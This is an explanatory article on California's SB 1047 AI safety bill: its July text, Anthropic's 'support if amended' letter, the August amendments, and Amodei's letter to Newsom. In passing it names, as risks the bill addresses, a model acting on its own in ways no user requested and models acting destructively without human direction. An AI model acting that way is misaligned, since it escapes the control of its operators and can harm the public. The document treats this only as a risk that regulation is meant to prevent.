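# Anthropic and California's SB 1047: the 2024 letters and the safety community's dispute over them

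## SB 1047 as it stood in July 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models to guard against catastrophe, and would have let the state sue those that didn't. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

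In between, the companies that the bill would have regulated argued over its wording. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and calls itself an AI safety and research company, refused in July to support the text then before the Assembly and asked for large changes. After legislators made some of them, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. People dispute whether that amounted to support, and whether the company made the bill better or weaker. Both arguments start from the early July text that Anthropic answered.

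### The people behind the bill

In California a bill's "sponsor" can be an outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. SB 1047 had three, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 18 hearing. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that in 2023 published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

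Many of the bill's strongest supporters came from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists, who gathered around the website LessWrong and are common in the San Francisco Bay Area, try to reason more carefully about evidence and probability, and were discussing the dangers of smarter-than-human machines long before ChatGPT. Effective altruists try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and many have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best uses of both. Together with researchers who share their concern, they make up the AI safety community. People who think that a catastrophe could be irreversible, and that competing companies will skimp on precautions, have an obvious reason to favor a law that requires precautions in advance. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had little sympathy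 for anyone training models above the bill's threshold who wanted to avoid its safety requirements. Anthropic recruited many of its staff from the same community, so its critics and defenders often knew each other.

The committee's list of registered supporters includes Redwood Research and FAR AI, which do technical safety research, and student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT. It also includes the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, registered as "support if amended", the formal position Anthropic later took. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade associations opposed the bill. They complained that it regulated the technology instead of its risky uses, and that it made developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

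### Which models, and which harms

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, reached its July form on July 3. It applied to "covered models", those whose training took both more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power at average cloud prices. No model on the market qualified. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of the day were at roughly a tenth of the operations threshold. From 2027 a new state office could change that threshold by regulation. The dollar threshold would rise with inflation, but only the legislature could otherwise change it.

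The bill also assigned responsibility for models altered by someone other than the original developer. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new one. If they used fewer, the original developer remained responsible for the altered copy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could meet this responsibility. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), while OpenAI said that a model's behavior begins to shift after fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. Someone else could therefore change a model considerably while staying far below the threshold.

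"Critical harm" was the bill's name for the disasters it aimed to prevent. The definition covered:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, carried out with precise instructions from a model, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
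- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information publicly available from sources other than a covered model, and harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed.

### What developers had to do

Most of the duties applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative still under the developer's control. The definition did not cover copies that outsiders had downloaded. The June amendments had narrowed the wording to address open-source developers' fear that the bill required a kill switch inside the model.

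The bill centered on the safety and security protocol (SSP), each developer's written plan for preventing critical harm. The plan had to name specific tests and the results that would count as good enough. It had to describe the tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, specify when the developer would shut the model down, and state its rules precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following them. The developer had to carry out the plan, make senior staff responsible for it, review it every year and give the state a copy.

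Above all, following the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill specified only that this phrase did not mean full or practical certainty, leaving open how much less would be enough. Developers had to "consider" guidance from the state, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other standard-setting bodies, but the July text did not require them to follow it. In a lawsuit, a court would have made the final decision on whether a protocol provided reasonable assurance.

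Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and had to put reasonable safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited commercial or public use of the model.

The developer had to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of a model's first release and every year after that. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate. The developer also had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. From 2028, an outside auditor would check compliance each year. The July text dropped a condition in the June version that would have barred release without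 a certificate from a state-accredited auditor.

These documents would go to the Frontier Model Division (FMD), a new state office under a five-member board with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community. The office would issue guidance, publish anonymized incident reports, charge fees, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. From 2027 it would update the computing thresholds.

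Several provisions went beyond the developers' own safety work. A know-your-customer rule required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to keep records on any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. They had to record who the customer was, how they paid and what they wanted the machines for, and keep the records for seven years. The rule covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second; at full capacity, the smallest of these would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. A separate section required both cluster operators and developers selling access to covered models to publish uniform prices.

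The whistleblower section was broad too. Employees could go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that their company was breaking the safety rules. They could also report a model that they believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and even if nobody had broken the law. The protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers working on dangerous capabilities.

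### When the Attorney General could sue

The enforcement section made it unlawful to breach any of these duties and let the Attorney General sue over any breach. The Labor Commissioner could enforce parts of the whistleblower section. The state could file a case before anyone was hurt, though harm affected what it could win.

For violations from January 1, 2026, the bill set civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for any later violation. These penalties did not require any harm. A judge could order a model modified, shut down or deleted only if it had caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or if it posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A single injury would meet this condition, so it was much easier to meet than critical harm. The section also let the state seek damages, punitive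 damages and its legal fees with no stated condition of harm, although a claim for damages ordinarily requires a loss to compensate.

Suppose that in 2026 a company spent $200 million on computing power to train a model, and the tests in its protocol were not enough to give reasonable assurance. Nobody had been hurt and no danger was imminent. Under the bill, the Attorney General could have sued for up to $20 million, or up to $60 million for a further violation, but could not have forced the company to take the model down.

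The committee's June analysis is an unreliable guide on penalties. It gives them as a share of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, but the June 5 text, in the copy on LegiPlex, had already replaced development cost with the cost of computing power at average market prices. Mowshowitz welcomed the change because a company can distort its own accounts more easily than a market price.

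The analysis also describes damages, shutdown orders and injunctions as depending on harm or imminent risk. In the June 5 text, this condition applied only to injunctions and similar orders. The July text extended it to shutdown orders but not to damages. Most importantly, both texts required only a violation for a civil penalty, and the analysis does not contradict this.

Anthropic (2024) therefore described the bill correctly when it told the Assembly Appropriations Committee, in a letter of July 23, that the state could sue for large penalties even where no harm had occurred. The letter called this power "pre-harm enforcement". The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* is consistent with this reading, as it lists a new limit on penalties for harmless violations among the August changes.

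### The plans that labs already had

By mid-2024 several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, had already voluntarily adopted safety plans like the SSP. Anthropic listed its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and a policy from the coding startup Magic as examples. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies committed to publish such plans.

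The RSP shows how they work. Anthropic tests each new generation of its models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model crosses a set risk threshold, the policy calls for stronger safety and security measures. Anthropic reported in July 2024 that it had applied the RSP to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company rich enough to train a covered model. It also admitted that its leaders had spent months drafting the policy and still found it full of ambiguities when they first used it.

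The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned that the bill was not onerous because it asked for procedures that developers already claimed to follow. That is fair as far as the contents of the plans go. The bill's main novelty was that someone outside the company could judge the plan. A lab that writes a voluntary policy decides for itself whether the tests are good enough, and it can rewrite the policy when it likes. Under the July text, a lab could still revise its protocol, but the protocol had to meet a legal standard, an executive had to swear to it, and the Attorney General could sue the company for falling short.

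### From introduction to veto

The July text was one of ten amended versions, five in each house, that the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists between the bill's introduction and its final passage. The table shows the main steps and Anthropic's two letters.

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 in the Senate |
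| May 21 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| June 18 | The Assembly's privacy committee approves it with amendments |
| July 2 | The Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it with amendments |
| July 3 | The Assembly amends the bill, producing the text that Anthropic answered |
| July 23 | Anthropic sends its "support if amended" letter to the Appropriations Committee |
| August 7 | The Appropriations Committee puts the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for costly bills |
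| August 15 | The committee releases the bill, with amendments |
| August 19 | The Assembly formally adopts those amendments |
| August 21 | Anthropic writes to Newsom about the amended bill |
| August 22 | The Assembly amends the bill for the last time |
| August 28 | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| August 29 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| September 9 | The bill goes to the governor |
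| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it |

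## Anthropic's July proposal to replace enforcement with liability

Anthropic (2024) set out its proposal in a seven-page letter dated July 23 to Buffy Wicks. Wicks chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to handle the bill before the full Assembly voted. Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, signed the letter and copied Wiener. Two days later, Axios reported the news in *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024), which it labeled an exclusive.

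In its July letter, Anthropic did not support the bill as written but promised its support if legislators made all the amendments it proposed. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result. Legislators made only some in August, so the letter did not commit Anthropic to supporting or rejecting the amended bill.

### What Anthropic wanted to keep

The company agreed that California should legislate. It thought that most models of the day could not yet cause a catastrophe, but that the trend made it very likely that models soon would, either because people misused them for cyberattacks and biological weapons or because the models acted destructively on their own. Anthropic, which was building such models itself, also conceded that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

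Anthropic wanted to preserve what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that frontier labs should have a plan like the SSP, be open and honest with the public about how it works, and have some incentive to make it effective. Anthropic blamed much of the opposition to SB 1047 on provisions outside this core and expected a shorter bill to win more support.

Anthropic asked for more public disclosure than the bill required. It wanted developers to publish their safety and security protocols (SSPs), with redactions where appropriate. Under the bill's July text, developers had to file their SSPs with the Frontier Model Division but did not have to make them public. The division would publish summarized findings from developers' compliance certificates.

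### Why it opposed the July text

Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. To penalize a lab for an inadequate plan, the state has to know what an adequate one looks like, and Anthropic argued that nobody knew this in 2024 because best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research. The company's own RSP, whose ambiguities it had admitted, was the first policy of its kind and less than a year old. A state agency writing standards for the whole industry could easily be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

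Mistakes of this kind might also be hard to undo. Anthropic compared safety plans to "wet clay" and feared that early rules would lock the industry into poor practices. This could happen because a lab that faces large penalties has good reason to keep using tests the state has accepted, even after its researchers find better ones.

In Anthropic's August letter to Newsom, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. He noted that such rules often work in aerospace and the car industry. He also thought that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. On those estimates, the looser system that Anthropic preferred could still be in force when serious misuse became possible.

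Anthropic's second objection was to the Frontier Model Division. It said the bill's enforcers had a broad yet vague mandate and had never built a frontier model. It thought people reasonably worried that the division would follow its own opinions or political agenda and end up hurting startups and independent developers as well as the large labs.

The division would have had a good deal of indirect power, even though developers only had to "consider" its guidance. Under the California Legislature's July text, the division's guidance could spell out developers' duties in more detail. The division would also have advised the Attorney General and drafted model jury instructions for the resulting lawsuits, and it had to address how those instructions should incorporate its own regulations. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, could have rejected the draft, but a lab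 that considered the guidance and didn't follow it would still have been taking a real legal risk.

Anthropic's remaining complaint was about provisions that it thought did little to prevent catastrophes. It argued that the uniform pricing provision had nothing to do with safety and might distort the market. It also said that the know-your-customer rule duplicated federal requirements, which it did not name, and that parts of the whistleblower section went further than the bill's purpose required.

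In Anthropic's August letter, Amodei explained why these extras bothered the company so much. He wrote that one of the worst things that could happen to the field would be for people to come to associate rules against catastrophe with burdensome or illogical regulation. He thought the bill's proponents had underrated this problem until very late.

### The deterrence model

Anthropic proposed to drop most pre-harm enforcement, and the new agency with it, in favor of deterrence. The state would let companies choose their own precautions and hold them responsible if they caused a catastrophe. Anthropic described the system in three parts:

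1. A company developing a model that costs more than $100 million to train must write and publish an SSP. The state does not prescribe or enforce the contents.
2. Before any harm, the state enforces only honesty and transparency. It makes sure that companies publish their plans and do not misrepresent whether they follow them.
3. If a catastrophe happens, and the SSP fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to it, the developer shares the liability. This holds even if someone else used the model to bring the catastrophe about.

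The detailed amendments gave the state somewhat more power than this summary suggests. The Attorney General could also sue a company for failing to implement its SSP, or over an imminent and catastrophic risk to public safety. A lab could write whatever plan it liked but had to carry it out.

On its own, this would encourage labs to promise very little, since a company with a modest plan has fewer promises to break. Liability was meant to counter that, because a weak plan would look bad in court after a catastrophe. Amodei acknowledged the problem in Anthropic's August letter, writing that publication alone would leave companies with weak plans facing only the "very soft incentive of public disapproval". He was open to other ways of strengthening the incentive, including insurance regulation and private regulators with their own incentive to prevent catastrophes.

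The liability amendment was also weaker than the summary suggested. It would have made the quality of a developer's SSP "a factor" in deciding whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The SSP could help or hurt the developer's case but would not decide it alone. The California Legislature included a version of this amendment in the final bill.

Anthropic argued that labs know their own technology best, and that deterrence would let them change their precautions as they learned more, without waiting for an agency to revise its rules. The bill would also no longer need a new agency. The company hoped to win over people who thought catastrophic risk was imaginary. A skeptical developer could decline to guard against risks it did not believe in, "at their own peril", and if it was right, it would have nothing to pay because there would be no catastrophe.

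One objection is that some disasters are too large to leave to the courts afterward. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. Anthropic answered that the prospect of liability would change how companies behaved before any harm occurred, but people in the safety community disagreed about whether it would.

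### Why a model is not a laptop

Unlike the trade associations, Anthropic wanted developers to be liable for some of the ways other people misused their models. It described this liability as the core of its proposal.

Anthropic based its argument on who can prevent the harm. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan and carry out a mass attack, courts would not hold the manufacturer responsible. Anthropic thought this was right, because a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent such use. An AI developer, however, can at least in principle train a model to refuse to take part in an attack and to resist people who try to use it for one. Anthropic reasoned that this ability gives the developer a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of its model and take reasonable measures to prevent them.

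The argument does not depend on refusals working every time, because the duty covers only reasonable measures. It is harder to apply to models that outsiders can download and retrain. As the Assembly committee had noted, a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so someone else may be able to train the refusals away. Anthropic did not address this case directly, but it said that several companies might share the fault for a catastrophe.

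The company presented all this as a way to strengthen and clarify tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Tort law already applied to AI developers, since the common law has no exception for harm caused by a computer. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape SB 1047, made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. He thought some companies had looked at Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, and wrongly concluded that nobody could sue them over software.

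A lawsuit over a terrorist attack would still have been difficult. Courts often find that a criminal's deliberate act breaks the link between someone else's carelessness and the injury, especially if the crime was hard to foresee. A statute under which a developer could share liability for downstream misuse would have weakened this defense.

### The amendments Anthropic requested

The table lists the changes in the letter. Anthropic presented the first six as its main requests and the other nine as examples of minor ones.

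| Subject | July text | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm | The Attorney General can sue over any breach | Allow it only for failing to develop, publish or implement an SSP, for materially false statements about one, or for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Proposed jury instructions compare the SSP with those of similar developers | Make SSP quality a factor in whether the developer took reasonable care |
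| Frontier Model Division | New office, which updates the computing thresholds from 2027 | Abolish it; let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models after public comment |
| Pricing | Developers and cluster operators publish uniform prices | Delete |
| Know-your-customer rule | Cluster operators keep records on very large customers | Delete |
| What whistleblowers can report | Breaches of the safety rules, or any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | False statements about the SSP, or failure to comply with it |
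| Description of tests | Detailed enough for third parties to repeat | Expect less precision and reproducibility |
| Outside testing | Arguably forbidden until someone has tested the model | Remove the catch-22 |
| Perjury | Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Remove perjury and criminal penalties |
| Critical harm | Includes other grave harms of comparable severity | Remove this category; exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives |
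| Access to the SSP | Developers file it with the division | Publish a redacted version and keep a copy for five years |
| Who counts as a whistleblower | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Developers' direct employees only |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater |
| Court-ordered deletion | Possible after harm or in case of imminent risk | "Full securing": delete all but a few highly secured copies |
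| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

Developers had to write their SSP before training began, and a large training run can last months. Anthropic thought it impractical to describe every later test in full, repeatable detail so far in advance. The catch-22 probably came from a rule that a developer must assess a model before "using" it or making it available. Read strictly, the rule could have stopped a lab from giving outside testers access until it had finished testing.

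Drawing on its experience of running its own models, Anthropic thought a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was more likely to distract the people dealing with an emergency than to help anyone. It opposed court-ordered deletion of models because this could permanently destroy something that had taken enormous time and resources to create. It also argued that any debate about military AI belonged at the federal level, since the federal government is responsible for defense.

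Anthropic worried that the whistleblower rules would extend to everyone from data labelers to food vendors, potentially hundreds of thousands of people. The bill's July text gives this complaint some support. It required "any contractor or subcontractor" of a developer to set up an anonymous reporting channel for its employees, send monthly updates to those who used it, and keep the records for at least seven years. The requirement was not limited to contractors who worked on AI.

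Anthropic's fine-tuning threshold would have been lower than the July threshold for the smallest covered models and higher for much larger ones. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million. For a model of that size, the July threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would be $30 million and Anthropic's would be $10 million, so someone who altered the model would become responsible for it after spending a third as much. For a model that cost ten times as much to train, the July threshold would still be $30 million, but Anthropic's would rise to $100 million, and the original developer would remain responsible through much more extensive changes. Anthropic said it wanted a more objective and predictable threshold that limited the bill's duties to larger companies.

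Under the July text, the division could have raised or lowered the computing threshold for covered models. Anthropic wanted the replacement agency to have the power only to raise it, so that regulators could remove models from the law but not add them.

Anthropic did not ask legislators in the letter to remove the full-shutdown requirement or the outside audits required from 2028. But the much narrower enforcement it proposed would have left the Attorney General little power to act on a breach of either requirement before harm occurred, unless the developer had committed to that requirement in its own SSP.

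### A plan with no test for biological misuse

Suppose that in 2026 a lab trains a covered model and publishes an SSP with careful tests for cyberattacks, but no test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has been hurt.

Under the California Legislature's July text, the lab would probably have broken the law before training started. Its SSP had to name tests sufficient for reasonable assurance against critical harm, which included harm from biological weapons. The Frontier Model Division would have received the plan and could have alerted the Attorney General to the missing test. The state could then have sued for a civil penalty. The lab might have replied that it had removed dangerous biology from the training data. A court would have had to decide whether this was enough, but the defense would have been difficult because the bill called for specific tests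 and results. Even if the state had won, a judge could not have ordered the lab to add the missing test until the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

Under Anthropic's version, the Attorney General would have had no case over the missing test, because the lab had published a plan and followed it. The state could have acted if the lab had skipped the cyberattack tests it promised, or had falsely told the public that its SSP covered biological weapons. It could also have acted if, for example, outside researchers had found that the model was guiding amateurs through the production of a pathogen, since that might count as an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, it would have been up to outside experts to notice the gap in the published plan and complain. An employee who reported the gap to the state could not have relied on the bill's whistleblower protection, because the lab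 had followed its SSP and had not lied about it.

If a terrorist group had used the model to make a pathogen and killed a large number of people, the state could have sought penalties and damages under the July text. The deaths would also have allowed a judge to order the model shut down or deleted. The court would still have asked whether the safety and security protocol (SSP) gave reasonable assurance.

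Under Anthropic's version, the court would have asked whether the lab took reasonable care, with the SSP as part of the evidence. It would probably have started by comparing the plan with other labs' plans. If most of them tested for biological misuse, as Anthropic did, this lab fell short of best practice. The court would then have had to decide whether the gap materially contributed to the attack, which would depend on whether a competent test would have revealed the danger and whether the lab could have done something about it. If the group got most of its help from textbooks, or if no test known at the time would have caught the problem, the lab might have escaped liability. Otherwise, it would have shared liability with the terrorists, and would probably have been the only defendant able to pay. Anthropic described SSPs as public documents that record what each company considers reasonable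 care, so the victims' lawyers could have used the lab's own plan to show that it never intended to test for biological misuse.

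## What the August amendments changed and whether Anthropic supported the result

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 on August 15 with many amendments from Wiener. The most important one removed the power Anthropic had objected to most, which would have let the state fine a developer whose violation had harmed nobody and created no imminent danger.

Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explained each change in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The exact wording is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version both houses passed. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists another amended version dated August 22, so a few details in the fourth column may date from a week after the committee acted.

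| Provision | July text | Anthropic's request | Amended bill | Request met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division (FMD) | New office under a five-member board | Abolish it; let the Government Operations Agency raise the computing threshold | No division; the agency updates thresholds, issues guidance and regulates audits, under a nine-member board | In part |
| Civil penalties before harm | For any violation from 2026 | Only for failing to write, publish or follow an SSP, for false statements about it, or for imminent catastrophic risk | Only for violations that cause injury, property damage or theft, or that pose an imminent risk to public safety | In full |
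| Injunctive relief | Only after harm or in case of imminent risk; can include deletion | Same limits as for penalties; "full securing" instead of deletion | No such condition; no mention of shutdown or deletion | Not at all on timing, in part on deletion |
| Standard for the SSP | "Reasonable assurance" | Leave the contents to the company; make SSP quality a factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", starting before training; SSP quality is a factor | In part |
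| Perjury | Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Remove | Developers sign ordinary statements of compliance | In full |
| Uniform pricing | Required | Delete | Deleted | In full |
| Know-your-customer rule (KYC) | Cluster operators keep records on very large customers | Delete | Kept, with fines capped at $10 million for related violations | Not at all |
| Whistleblowers | Can report any safety breach or dangerous model; contractors must run their own reporting channels | Limit to false statements about the SSP and failure to follow it; direct employees only | Can report the same things; contractors' staff use the developer's channel | In part |
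| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Not at all |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | In part |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028, with optional guidance for auditors | None | Yearly from 2026, with binding rules for auditors | No request |

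### Fines and court orders

The amendments limited civil penalties more than Anthropic had asked. A breach would bring a penalty only if someone was hurt or lost property, or if danger was imminent, though the harm did not have to be catastrophic. This applied even to breaches that Anthropic had agreed the state should police, such as lying about an SSP.

The August amendments did, however, make injunctions more widely available by dropping the condition of harm or imminent risk. Calvin's overview explains that California law already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which makes the bar "high but reachable". Even so, the amended bill let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce any of its duties before anyone was harmed.

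The lab in the earlier example publishes an SSP with no test for biological misuse. Under the August text, the state could no longer have fined the lab before any harm occurred. The Attorney General could instead have asked a judge to order the lab to fix its plan. Deaths from a biological weapon are clearly irreparable, so the two sides would probably have argued about how likely they were. An outside auditor would also have had to assess the plan, and an employee who reported the gap would have had whistleblower protection. Anthropic's version provided for the court order, the audit and the whistleblower protection only if the risk was imminent.

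### The safety plan and the agency

The California Legislature adopted Anthropic's liability amendment in a slightly longer form. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its SSP, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive".

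Anthropic had wanted courts to apply the reasonable care test after a catastrophe, but the legislature also made reasonable care a duty that began before training. A developer with a careless plan would have been breaking the law from the start, though the state could have done little except seek an injunction. The bill also kept most of its list of what an SSP had to contain. Developers still had to describe a testing procedure in advance, but they could now wait to record the specific tests in repeatable detail, as long as they did so before release.

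The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division but gave its three most important jobs to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. The agency could still raise or lower the computing threshold, although Anthropic had wanted to allow only increases. Zvi Mowshowitz explained in his *Guide to SB 1047* why the power to lower it hardly mattered. A covered model also had to cost more than $100 million, and he expected 10^26 operations to cost much less than that by 2027. Lowering the computing threshold would then bring no new models under the law, while raising it could still exempt some.

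The new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning would also have made little difference at first. At the $30 million price assumed earlier for 3 × 10^25 operations, anyone who reached the computing threshold would already have spent more than $10 million. The minimum would matter only after computing prices had fallen by two-thirds. Calvin presented it as permanent protection for people who adapt open-source models, since no agency could change it. The legislature did not adopt Anthropic's alternative, a minimum of 10 percent of the original model's cost.

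### Who got the credit

In a statement in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener called Anthropic a world leader in both innovation and safety and said he had accepted a number of its proposals, though not all of them. He told TechCrunch that he believed the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. He told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom.

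The sponsors credited a wider range of groups for the amendments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* described them as a response to "various stakeholders, including Anthropic". Calvin's overview credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and does not name Anthropic.

The amended bill still let the Attorney General sue over any violation, but it limited what the state could win. The trade press gave Anthropic most of the credit for the changes and exaggerated what the company had won. TechRepublic reported that Anthropic had persuaded the state to remove language exposing developers who broke the law to legal action from the Attorney General. Silicon Republic reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, although it added that the state could still ask a company to stop a dangerous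 operation.

Mowshowitz was more accurate when he wrote that Anthropic was behind many of the last amendments. The removal of the division, the perjury clause and the pricing rule all match requests in Anthropic's July letter. The letter may not have caused these changes, because others had complained about the same provisions, and Calvin attributed the pricing change to feedback from startups and larger companies. The binding rules for auditors cannot have come from the July letter, which did not mention audits.

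### Was it "halfway"?

Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill appeared to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". A count of the 15 requests in its July letter supports this. The final text met five of them in full or very nearly:

- SSP quality as a factor in liability;
- no uniform pricing;
- no perjury clause;
- published SSPs;
- clear permission to evaluate a model before release.

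The August amendments partly met six of Anthropic's requests, including those on pre-harm enforcement, the Frontier Model Division and fine-tuning. They did not meet four others, which concerned the know-your-customer rule, the reporting deadline, what whistleblowers could report, and the definition of critical harm. That definition kept the catch-all category Anthropic had called vague. It also did not exclude military uses, though the bill made an exception where its safety rules strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

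The perjury clause was plainly less important than pre-harm enforcement, so the two should not count equally. Anthropic got much more than half of what it wanted on limiting the state's power to fine a lab for a poor plan before anyone was hurt. It had less success in removing the state's say over the plan itself, because the bill kept the legal standard, the required contents and the state guidance. The audit requirements also became stricter. Audits would now begin in 2026, although the agency's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027.

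Anthropic's letter slightly understated how much the amendments had changed the bill's whistleblower protections. It listed these protections among the issues that the amendments had not addressed. But contractors no longer had to set up their own reporting channels, which resolved much of Anthropic's complaint about burdening food vendors.

### Amodei's letter to Newsom

Dario Amodei wrote the August letter a week before the Assembly voted. He gave Newsom the "pros and cons" of the bill to inform the governor's decision, and advice on regulating AI whether or not the bill became law.

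The first benefit he described was transparency. Some companies still had no safety plan, others had been vague about theirs, and he thought nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. He saw very little downside in requiring every developer to adopt an SSP and be honest about it, while leaving the plan's details "up to them".

This description made the bill sound better than it was. Companies could decide the details only within the limits of reasonable care and the list of required contents. The bill's explicit ban on misleading statements about an SSP covered only statements that already violated another state law. Requiring developers to publish their plans and audit reports, with redactions, would have done more for honesty because outsiders could have checked their claims.

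The second benefit was deterrence, because the bill now linked developers' liability for foreseeable misuse to the quality of their safety and security protocols. Anthropic said it already invested heavily in safety and wanted the whole industry to have an incentive to do the same.

The third benefit Amodei named drew on Anthropic's July argument that AI safety was too immature a science for detailed rules. He still thought so, but added that this was also a reason to push companies to invest in that science instead of only making their models more powerful. A developer that expects a court to examine its SSP has a reason to work out early how its models might be misused and how to prevent it.

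Amodei was most worried about how the audits would work. The Government Operations Agency would issue optional guidance on safety plans and write binding rules for auditors. Because auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its requirement of reasonable care, they might come to treat the guidance as the test of reasonable care. Developers would not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations, but they would have to publish a redacted version of the report and give the Attorney General access to the rest. As he best understood it, this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm occurred. He thought the audit system could work well if the rules were good, but that bad rules could distract auditors from the core safety questions.

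He also called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach", though he said it was much narrower than the previous pre-harm enforcement. The state's powers as a whole were much narrower because the fines had gone, but the July text had restricted injunctions more tightly than the August amendments did.

Amodei wrote that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". He expected it to affect Anthropic and other large labs while mostly exempting smaller companies, and said the amendments had greatly reduced his worries about innovation. He thought the remaining burdens would probably be manageable if the executive branch was judicious, and he urged the government to focus on catastrophic risks and not use the law for unrelated goals. Newsom could have instructed the Government Operations Agency to do this, but the Attorney General,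 who would have decided when to sue, is elected separately.

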